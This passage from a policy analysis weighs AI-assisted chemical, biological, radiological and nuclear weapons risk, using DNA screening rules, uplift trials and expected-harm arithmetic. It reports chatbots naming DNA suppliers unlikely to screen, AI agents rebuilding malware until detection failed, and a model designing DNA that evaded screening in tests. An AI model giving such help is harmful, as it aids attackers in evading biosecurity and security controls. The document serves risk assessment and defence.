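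Existing controls leave less of the chemical risk in place. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declare their relevant plants and stocks, and OPCW inspectors visit them. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) note that the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, and they call the attacks of the past fifty years small and isolated. That description understates the record, which includes the attack on Halabja. Declarations may also be incomplete. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile, but international investigators later held its forces responsible for further attacks, several of them with sarin.

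OPCW inspections concentrate on industrial sites that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, so a small private laboratory would not normally be inspected. Stopping small groups therefore depends on export controls, rules on the sale of precursors (the starting chemicals) and suppliers who notice odd orders. These safeguards are patchy because so many of the chemicals have ordinary uses. In the United States, the federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

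Controls that work from lists can also miss new chemicals. Chaudhry and Klein describe an exercise in which a toxicology company used its drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules and got some 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Most of the new ones, and their main precursors, were on no government watch-list. The molecules were predictions, so someone would still have to make the substance and survive doing so. The treaty's ban would apply to them anyway, because it depends on what a chemical is for, but a customs officer checking a list would not find most of the new ones.

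**Radiological.** Making knowledge freely available changes little, because an attacker needs little of it. Protection comes almost entirely from securing radioactive sources through licences, locks, tracking and the return of old sources. Hospitals can also replace some sources with machines that contain no radioactive material, which removes the target. The IAEA's code of conduct on sources is not legally binding, and national systems have gaps. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its undercover investigators had bought radioactive material they were not authorised to own. In Goiânia more knowledge would have saved lives, because neither the scrap collectors nor their neighbours knew what the glowing powder was.

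**Biological.** The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it in 1975 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001. Many countries license laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, which makes it harder to steal or buy a sample. But Anthropic's second reason for concern about biology is that material barriers have been falling, because DNA synthesis is cheaper, reagent kits are standard and equipment is easy to get. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls DNA synthesis controls and export controls the primary regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, and says enforcement is too weak to keep pace. The other barrier is the need for practical laboratory skill, and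 how much AI lowers that barrier is a question about uplift.

### DNA synthesis screening in late 2026

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. When the company screens an order, software compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff investigate any match and check who the customer is. Screening takes place where information turns into physical material, so it would still work against someone who already had all the necessary knowledge. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how, in 2006, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not properly checked the order. The larger companies then adopted common screening rules, which stayed voluntary for years.

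On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, replacing a 2024 framework that had relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers on a public government list. To be listed, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers' identity, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

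The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, assesses the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against a whole university. The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, which must block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, a later president can revise it, and NIST's part depends on "the availability of funding".

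As of early December 2026, the US requires screening only as a condition of federal funding, and that requirement is still being phased in. No federal law requires a company to screen an order from a private buyer. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Amateurs and terrorist groups, the customers planners have in mind, have none either. Their orders are screened only if the supplier chooses to screen everyone. Many suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may well do so, as NTI says, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost.

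Congress has two bills that would close this gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules. The House has its own version, and in mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass them in its next term. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for legal requirements to screen orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

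California's governor signed the state's own gene-synthesis law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). The May version barred companies from making or selling benchtop machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026). The White House replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed, so anyone relying on the state law will need to check which federal document the final text names.

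Elsewhere the rules are weaker or unfinished. Mehta and Hopkins list the United Kingdom's October 2024 guidance as voluntary and New Zealand's bill as stalled. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported that health ministers held only their first debate on the proposal in June 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. China has no national rules, though some large Chinese suppliers follow voluntary industry rules.

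US rules also have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins put American buyers at 30 to 40 percent of the world market and think US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Their estimate of half is more realistic for a law covering the whole American market than for the November policy.

How much screening prevents depends on its quality as well as its coverage. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) says that Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applied to those that screen, someone ordering a dangerous sequence from a randomly chosen supplier would be stopped about 72 percent of the time, but someone who knew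 which suppliers didn't screen would hardly ever be stopped. Sentinel therefore also wants policies that keep bad actors from telling which suppliers might let an order through.

Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. More capable AI agents may also make many current methods inadequate without further patches, and they concede that screening may prove less robust than they once hoped. Wang Fang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, describes similar reservations among several biologists about the November policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought its 50-nucleotide limit left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it exempts machines already in laboratories, and that an organism can be altered without ordering its DNA at all.

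For now, planners should treat screening as a partial control whose written rules are getting stronger while the techniques it has to catch also improve. They should give material controls some credit for reducing biological risk, but less than for reducing nuclear risk.

### Two errors in counting controls

The most common mistake is to count the same control twice. In an invented case, 1,000 groups try to make a weapon over some long period. Ten percent solve the technical problems without AI, and 30 percent do with it. Only 2 percent of groups can get the material in either case. Two groups succeed without AI and six with it, so AI accounts for four extra successes.

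Suppose an analyst then cuts those four successes by 98 percent because the material is very hard to get. The result, 0.08, is fifty times too small because the calculation already included the 2 percent. Discounting a historical attack rate for existing controls is the same mistake. Past attacks are rare partly because the controls worked, so the rate already includes their effect. The safest method is to list the steps an attacker must complete and apply each control once, at the step where it acts.

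Multiplying the two percentages assumes that technical success and access to material are unrelated. If only states and well-connected groups can get the material, and those groups already had their own experts, then the 200 newcomers who succeed technically with AI's help will all fail to get the material, and AI will add no successes. AI could also weaken the controls on material. Chaudhry and Klein cite an experiment at MIT in which students without technical training used chatbots for an hour and obtained, among other things, the names of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. If AI raised access to material from 2 to 3 percent in the example, nine groups would succeed, and AI would account for seven of the successes instead of four.

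The other mistake is to credit a control against attackers it was never meant to stop. IAEA and OPCW inspections are meant to catch governments that cheat. They reduce the danger from small groups indirectly, by shrinking the stocks that someone could steal, but inspectors don't look for rented laboratories. An analyst would be making this mistake by rating chemical terrorism as well controlled because 193 countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Tokyo attack came two years before the treaty took effect. Even if it had been in force, its routine inspections would probably have missed Aum's factory, because Japan could not have declared a plant it didn't know about.

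Other controls work better against small groups than against states. DNA screening and rules on precursor sales can stop an amateur who has to buy supplies, but a government can build its own synthesizers and make its own chemicals. Staff with legitimate access can get around both kinds of control. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who needed neither a supplier nor a foreign programme. A planner therefore needs at least two estimates of how much the controls in each domain prevent, one for states and one for small groups, and should pair each with an estimate of how much AI helps the same people.

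## Estimating what AI adds in each domain

The usual argument for putting biology first is that AI helps most when the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge and least when it is a lack of material. This rule of thumb is sound for small groups that start with nothing, but it works less well for governments. It is also easy to misapply by measuring AI's help the wrong way.

### Why a ratio can mislead

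*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses the yearly risk from a weapon as N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt completes every step, and H is the harm from a successful attack. P is the product of the chances of completing each step.

In a hypothetical biological project with four steps, an actor has a 30 percent chance of completing each of two knowledge steps, a 20 percent chance of managing the laboratory work and a 50 percent chance of getting the material. The whole project has a 0.9 percent chance of success. If a model raises the chance of completing each knowledge step to 90 percent, the project's chance of success rises to 8.1 percent. If the project is nuclear, with a 0.1 percent chance of getting the material and the other odds unchanged, the same help raises the chance of success from 0.0018 percent to 0.0162 percent.

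AI has multiplied the chance of success by nine in both projects, but the biological gain is 500 times larger in percentage points. For AI to add as much expected harm in the nuclear case, the nuclear attack would have to do 500 times as much damage as the biological one, or people would have to attempt it 500 times as often. A planner should therefore compare the change in the chance of success, and treat a published ratio as only one input.

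The multiplication can also understate the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that an actor who fails to get material one way may try another. If five independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 41 percent.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In 2025 Anthropic published results from a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave the internet group's plans an average score of 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for plans made with Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70 times as high) and 63 percent for those made with Claude Opus 4 (2.53 times). Opus 4 was below the company's threshold of 2.8 times, and every plan had critical failures. Anthropic still applied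 stronger protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

Later models have raised users' scores, but users still make serious errors. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card (the developer's account of a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the results of a virology trial. Average scores ranged from 27 percent in the control group to 68 percent for people using Mythos Preview as an agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself. Participants with Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

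*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems that could be solved on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 percent for those who could use several leading models. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI were more accurate than experts who had only the internet, though the experts spent just 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

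One exception to AI's benefit was a long virology task for which Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58 percent and those with it scored 53 percent, a difference too small to mean much. Model refusals and a missing part of the instructions make this result harder to interpret, but it fits the idea that much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information.

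None of these participants had to make anything work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory performance in 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks. They worked without teachers on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

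With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

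| Trial | What participants did | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wrote a plan in up to two days | 25% average score | 42% (Sonnet 4), 63% (Opus 4) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | about 5% accuracy | about 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Carried out laboratory work over eight weeks | 6.6% finished the core tasks | 5.2% |

A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from studies with such different designs. Still, the computer study and the laboratory trial used several of the same models, so the choice of model probably explains little of the gap between their results. More likely, help with answers and plans only partly carries over to physical work.

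### How much protection hands-on skill gives

Scientists disagree about how long that gap will last, mainly because they disagree about hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge. In 2024 OpenAI said that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons, because the work needs hands-on skills that a model can't replace. The blog Planned Obsolescence objected that the evidence came from three multiple-choice tests, all about biology. On one of these, the final model scored 81 percent and experts using Google scored 79 percent.

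In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

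A novice may not be able to follow guidance even if it is accurate, and the laboratory trial suggests that few novices could, even with better models. But the trial's participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks, while a determined attacker might keep going for a year.

An earlier pilot, run by Anthropic in 2024, complicates both positions. Eight people attempted basic laboratory tasks, and the pilot found no benefit from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. If tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, the danger without AI is greater than people assumed. But that doesn't mean AI adds more, since people who can learn laboratory skills from videos don't need a model to teach them.

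The details of the larger trial support the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, but 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the AI group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Joining pieces of DNA proved much harder than expected, and the models often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong supplies. These errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge, which developers can fix, and the researchers mention newer biology tools that make fewer of them. The figure of 1.4 therefore describes novices using the chatbots of mid-2025, and it is likely to be higher for the models of late 2026.

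The developers' own judgments have become firmer since then. When OpenAI released an agent in July 2025, it treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry only as a precaution; *ChatGPT agent* reports no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urges Anthropic to work with third parties to develop new tests of expert-level help, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

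Some newer trials compare a new model with an existing model instead of the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small planning trial that compared the company's model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result. This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether one more release adds risk, but not for dividing effort among domains, because each new model could add almost nothing to the one before it even if the whole series adds a great deal.

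### States, agents and observed misuse

The material barrier protects only against people who don't already have the material. Suppose the actor in the invented nuclear project is a government with its own stock, so it is certain to complete the material step. Its scientists already have a 90 percent chance at each knowledge step, and a model raises that to 95 percent. The chance of finishing the project rises from 16.2 percent to about 18 percent. That is only about 1.1 times the original chance, but the gain in percentage points is over 100 times what AI added for the group that had to find its own material.

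*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the same point about biology. States may get less relative uplift because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement can matter more when they combine it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical or biological weapons. Comparable help for a nuclear programme would involve engineering and procurement, and no public trial has measured it.

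AI agents can also do work as well as give advice. The clearest public evidence of this comes from spying and crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used Claude throughout its operations. When security software detected the group's tools, the group's agents rebuilt them until the software no longer detected them. The group also stole files on a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, parts list and suppliers. A weapons programme that wanted to copy foreign technology would need to do similar work.

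Anthropic sorts the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas. These include biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list shows that people have attempted biological misuse, but it doesn't establish a rate for any domain, because the company chose the most notable and novel cases from those it had detected on its own service. Only one case, the illicit copying of a model, involved its most capable models.

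### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Only one large public study covers all four domains. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 novices. Each novice wrote an attack plan for an assigned scenario. Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

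The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. The table's two right-hand columns give the experts' estimates for plans made with AI.

| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
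| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not tested |

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the rule of thumb, even though AI helped most in the domain where an attacker needs the least scientific knowledge. The study measured improvements in planning, and nobody had to carry out a plan, whereas the main protection against a dirty bomb is the difficulty of getting a radioactive source. The result does suggest that developers shouldn't assume radiological questions are harmless. Gupta and colleagues report that extra training and an updated filter brought the model back below the thresholds, which is encouraging evidence that the problem is tractable.

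Radiological risk would get a small weight even with a large ratio if few deaths are at stake. In the invented severity figures used earlier, the worst radiological attacks accounted for 0.5 expected deaths a year, compared with 2,000 for biology. Tripling the radiological figure would add one expected death a year, plus whatever the planner allows for economic damage and fear.

The low biological result may mean that this particular model was weak in biology, so it is weak evidence about models that do much better on virology tests. The nuclear result is narrower still. The scenario involved smuggling material across a border on a budget of $75,000, and participants didn't have to design or build a weapon. A planner can infer almost nothing from the lack of meaningful uplift there about how much AI would help a government's engineers.

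Little other public evidence covers chemistry specifically. In the Amazon study, AI improved the practical side of revised chemical plans, such as avoiding detection, by almost enough to count as a material improvement, but it didn't improve their science. *Section 2* lists chemical testing of Claude Mythos Preview by two experts. Developers often rely on biology tests to judge chemical risk.

The public evidence on nuclear risk is older. In December 2024, after experts probed its o1 model, OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that it had used only unclassified information and would need the US government's help for a fuller assessment. That finding is now two years old, which is too old to use as an estimate for current models.

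### Turning a test score into expected deaths

The weights are based on expected harm, so a planner can't put any of these scores into them directly. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, shows how to convert the scores. In outline, the method multiplies the number of attempts by the change in their success rate and by the harm of a successful attempt. It covers only epidemics that one to five people cause deliberately and that kill more than 10,000 people.

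Righetti splits the calculation into six factors and estimates them separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, science graduates and everyone else. For science graduates without AI, the steps are:

- About 20 million people have the education and enough money.
- About 1 percent of them could make a virus in a laboratory, which leaves 200,000.
- About a third of those would also manage the practical side, such as getting supplies without being caught, which leaves 66,000.
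- About 0.03 per million would try in a given year, or roughly one attempt every 500 years.
- About one attack in five would grow into an epidemic.
- An epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average.

Multiplying these gives about 1,000 expected deaths a year. In the AI scenario, Righetti assumes that a hypothetical test shows AI raising the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1 to 11 percent, and that AI can help them write a satisfactory attack plan. Righetti also doubles the share who would try. Several experts interviewed for the study thought that people are more likely to try if they expect to succeed. Expected deaths for science graduates rise to about 22,000 a year. The next table shows the same calculation for all three groups.

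| Group | Expected deaths a year without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Science graduates | 1,000 | 22,000 |
| Everyone else | 300 | 6,600 |

Science graduates account for about two-thirds of the increase because they far outnumber the PhDs and are much less likely to already have the ability that AI provides, though most of the PhDs lack it too.

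These sums use single central values, but Righetti also ran simulations that varied every factor. The median result rose from 2,000 deaths a year (90 percent range: 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work put the rise at 2,000 to 8,000.

A planner needs the mean of the simulations rather than the median, because the mean fully counts rare and terrible outcomes. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as products of uncertain factors often do, those ranges imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. The increase used in the weight would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

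Hong and colleagues estimated from pooled trial results that AI made success in the core laboratory sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If that estimate replaces the assumed elevenfold improvement, and the share who would try stays the same, AI adds about 300 expected deaths a year from attempts by science graduates, with a range from 300 fewer to 1,300 more. The earlier assumption added about 21,000, some 65 times as many. The effect of current models is probably between these two cases, and a laboratory trial with 2026 models would reduce the uncertainty more than another written test.

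The weakest input is the number of people who would try. Righetti puts it at 0.3 per million a year for biologists with PhDs, but thinks it could be ten times higher or lower. An error that affected every group by the same factor would not change the ratio between the two scenarios, but it would distort comparisons with chemical or nuclear risk, which depend on the actual number of deaths.

Estimates of the chance of success can also differ widely. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses another method to turn a model's answers into expected casualties. For anthrax, it calculated a 1.18 percent chance of success, while two annotators with PhD-level training estimated 16.5 percent. A planner who used a calculation for one domain and expert ratings for another could accidentally create a fourteenfold difference between them.

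### Using a range where the public record is blank

Nobody has published a trial of whether AI helps people design or build a nuclear weapon. This is a poor reason to estimate AI's contribution as zero, because a government that ran such a trial would probably keep the result secret whatever it was. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude models and helped to build a nuclear classifier for them, but the detailed results are not public.

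Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI gives substantial nuclear uplift. The planner also thinks governments would stay silent 95 percent of the time if they had found such uplift and 90 percent of the time if they had not. If governments say nothing, the planner's estimate should rise only slightly, to about 21 percent.

The alternative is to write down the lowest and highest plausible values and see whether the decision changes between them. The invented severity figures were 2,000 expected deaths a year for the worst biological attacks by small groups and 50 for nuclear ones. If AI raises the biological figure by 30 to 600 percent, it adds 600 to 12,000 deaths a year. If it raises the nuclear figure by zero to 100 percent, it adds at most 50.

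The nuclear estimate also needs a term for states. Suppose one government has a 2 percent chance each year of completing a weapon, a completed weapon has a 1 percent chance of eventual use, and its use would kill a million people. That is 200 expected deaths a year. If AI raises the government's chance of completing the weapon by up to half, to as much as 3 percent, it adds as many as 100 expected deaths a year, and the nuclear range becomes zero to 150.

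Assuming equal tractability and the earlier example's 20 biological and two nuclear person-years, dividing by existing effort puts the value of the next person-year between 30 and 600 in biology and between zero and 75 in nuclear. The ranges overlap, but their midpoints are 315 and 37.5. If biology is valued at its midpoint, it ranks first even against the highest nuclear value, so the planner could give it the next person-year without waiting for a test in the nuclear domain.

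That conclusion depends on the 1 percent chance of eventual use. If that chance is 10 percent, the top of the nuclear range rises to 525 per person-year, well above biology's midpoint, and a classified test of how much AI helps a state programme could change the decision. A planner who cannot see the test result can still ask someone with clearance whether it falls in the upper or lower half of the range.

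## Deciding whether to treat the domains as one category

The estimates so far have been separate for each domain, but most of the laws and company policies that developers follow group all four under one CBRN heading. The shared heading does little harm unless a developer also relies on one test, one threat scenario or one verdict for all four.

### Five questions for each pair

A planner should give two domains a single estimate and a single decision only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

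- Would the same kind of actor try both?
- Does the same bottleneck stop most attempts?
- Does a low score on one domain's test reliably mean that the model is also weak in the other?
- Would the same safeguard work about equally well against both?
- Would plausible attacks in both domains pass the same harm threshold, meaning the level of damage at which a rule starts to apply?

The answers in the table are judgments drawn from past attacks, existing controls and the published AI trials.

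| Pair | Actor | Bottleneck | Test | Safeguard | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Partly | Partly | Not shown | Partly | Only if it is low |
| Chemical and radiological | Mostly | No | No | Partly | Only if it counts property damage |
| Chemical and nuclear | States only | No | Not shown | Partly | Only if it is low |
| Biological and radiological | Partly | No | No | Partly | Only if it counts property damage |
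| Biological and nuclear | States only | No | Not shown | Partly | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear | Rarely | Partly | No | Partly | Only if it counts property damage |

No two of the domains qualify as one category. Chemical and biological weapons come closest, and Aum Shinrikyo worked on both. The cult released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 without harming anyone, and later killed people with sarin. The bottleneck that made its biological attack fail did not stop its chemical attacks.

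The answers about tests rely on the Amazon study, in which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for radiological plans and none for the other three domains. A low score in another domain was therefore not evidence of low radiological risk. For the remaining pairs of domains, nobody has published evidence that one test can replace the other.

The safeguard answers are all "partly" because only some protections work in all four domains. Checking who holds an account and preventing model theft help in every domain. But a filter trained on virology questions won't necessarily catch a question about nerve agents, and DNA screening doesn't help control uranium.

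Domains that fail the full test can still share any work they have in common. For example, a company can run one system of account checks for all four domains, even if it needs a separate set of test questions for each.

The same questions can also justify splitting a domain. Anthrax and a contagious virus are both biological, but they require different laboratory work, and only the virus could start a pandemic. Toxins may belong with chemicals for some purposes. A further split is useful only if it would change a test, safeguard or decision.

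### Objections to the broad label

Critics of the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" made a similar argument long before it reached AI policy. In a 1998 *Arms Control Today* article, *Dismantling the Concept of "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that one term should not cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are far more destructive and much harder to defend against. The practical worry was that the shared term made it easier to justify threatening nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack.

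Critics found a second example in the Iraq war. In *WMD in Iraq* (2004), Joseph Cirincione, Jessica Mathews and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment argued that officials had merged three very different threats into one, which distorted the cost-benefit analysis of the war. Evidence about chemical weapons could be mistaken for evidence about nuclear ones.

The term "weapons of mass destruction" has also broadened, and by 2013 its legal use no longer indicated much about the scale of an attack. US criminal law counts ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction, and that year federal prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one.

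In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance on the risks of generative AI that included "CBRN Information" as one of twelve risk categories. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, dated 2 June, called this category both too broad and too narrow. The category would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature, but not a robotic laboratory that could build a pathogen without giving anyone information.

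The center asked NIST to rename the category "CBRN Capabilities", to separate the four domains, or to do both. Its main argument for separation was that each risk would require quite different actions from organisations. For example, AI tools for designing biological molecules were advancing quickly, while comparable radiological and nuclear tools were not. The center noted that its staff were experts only in biological risks, so its comments are stronger evidence for treating biology separately than for how to treat the other three domains.

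Treating the domains separately did not mean giving them equal attention. Because organisations have limited resources, the center wanted them to start with the worst biological risks, such as tools that make it much easier to recreate an extinct virus, instead of assessing every possible misuse of biology.

NIST accepted part of this. The final version of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) still groups the four domains in one category, called "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The section on that category discusses chemical and biological threats in some detail but mentions radiological and nuclear weapons only as part of the abbreviation.

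In February 2026, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, made a broader challenge in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*. They welcome companies' work on pandemics but say that pandemic risk is not an adequate proxy for other threats. Making and using sarin, improvised explosives or biological agents that don't spread between people involves entirely different technical steps from making and using a virus, so each needs distinct tests.

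They also think the field pays too much attention to a lone terrorist with a virus and too little to states and organised groups. They argue that companies can't correct this alone because they lack classified intelligence, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users.

Hersman and Nelson present no test results, and their suggestion that someone exploring a chemical attack may be rehearsing for a later biological one is speculative. Aum moved the other way, from failed biological attacks to sarin. Its interest in one domain was still a warning about the other, which supports watching both. Hersman and Nelson's argument about technical steps is stronger, and developers' documents provide some evidence for it.

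### When biology tests stand in for chemistry

A proxy evaluation is a test in one area used to judge ability in another. Anthropic relied partly on proxies for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. It did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help, and all five of its automated weapons tests covered biology.

Chemical experts had already tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found it good at pulling together published research but prone to errors that would make a project fail. Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview on the biological tests or on a test of organic chemistry, so Anthropic concluded that the earlier findings set an upper limit on Opus 4.8's chemical risk.

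This is better than judging chemistry from biology alone, because it includes one chemistry test and some direct evidence about a similar model. But organic chemistry is only one part of a weapons project, and the biological tests were not fully reliable even for biology. In one test, Opus 4.8 designed DNA fragments that got past screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview did so for none. Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised Mythos Preview. That may well be right, but if a company uses biology scores to judge chemistry, such errors will affect its assessment of chemistry too.

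Anthropic did more direct chemical testing later in the year. For Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR counted just three experts who gave feedback on chemical weapons, and found no sign that an outside organisation had assessed the model's chemical and biological risks before release.

Using a model's score in one domain as a proxy for its ability in another saves time, and it is reasonable while scientific abilities rise together. They can stop doing so when a developer treats the domains differently. For example, removing virology papers from the training data may lower a model's biology score without weakening its chemistry. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes how the creators of Evo, a biological design model, made a similar cut by leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans.

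A developer can check whether one test is a good proxy for another by giving both to a range of models. If 12 of 20 models scored low on biology, and three of those 12 scored high on chemistry, a low biology score would be falsely reassuring a quarter of the time. Even if none of the 12 scored high on chemistry, the true rate of false reassurance could be as high as 22 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The sample should include models from which developers have removed biological but not chemical knowledge, because the proxy is most likely to fail on those models.

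Tests of AI models on chemistry itself already exist. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on AI and chemical weapons by osint4cbrne, lists several, including ChemBench, which tests chemical reasoning, and ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 prompts. These mostly measure a model's knowledge or its refusals. They provide little evidence of whether a person could carry out a project with the model's help, but they are still a closer match for chemical risk than a virology exam.

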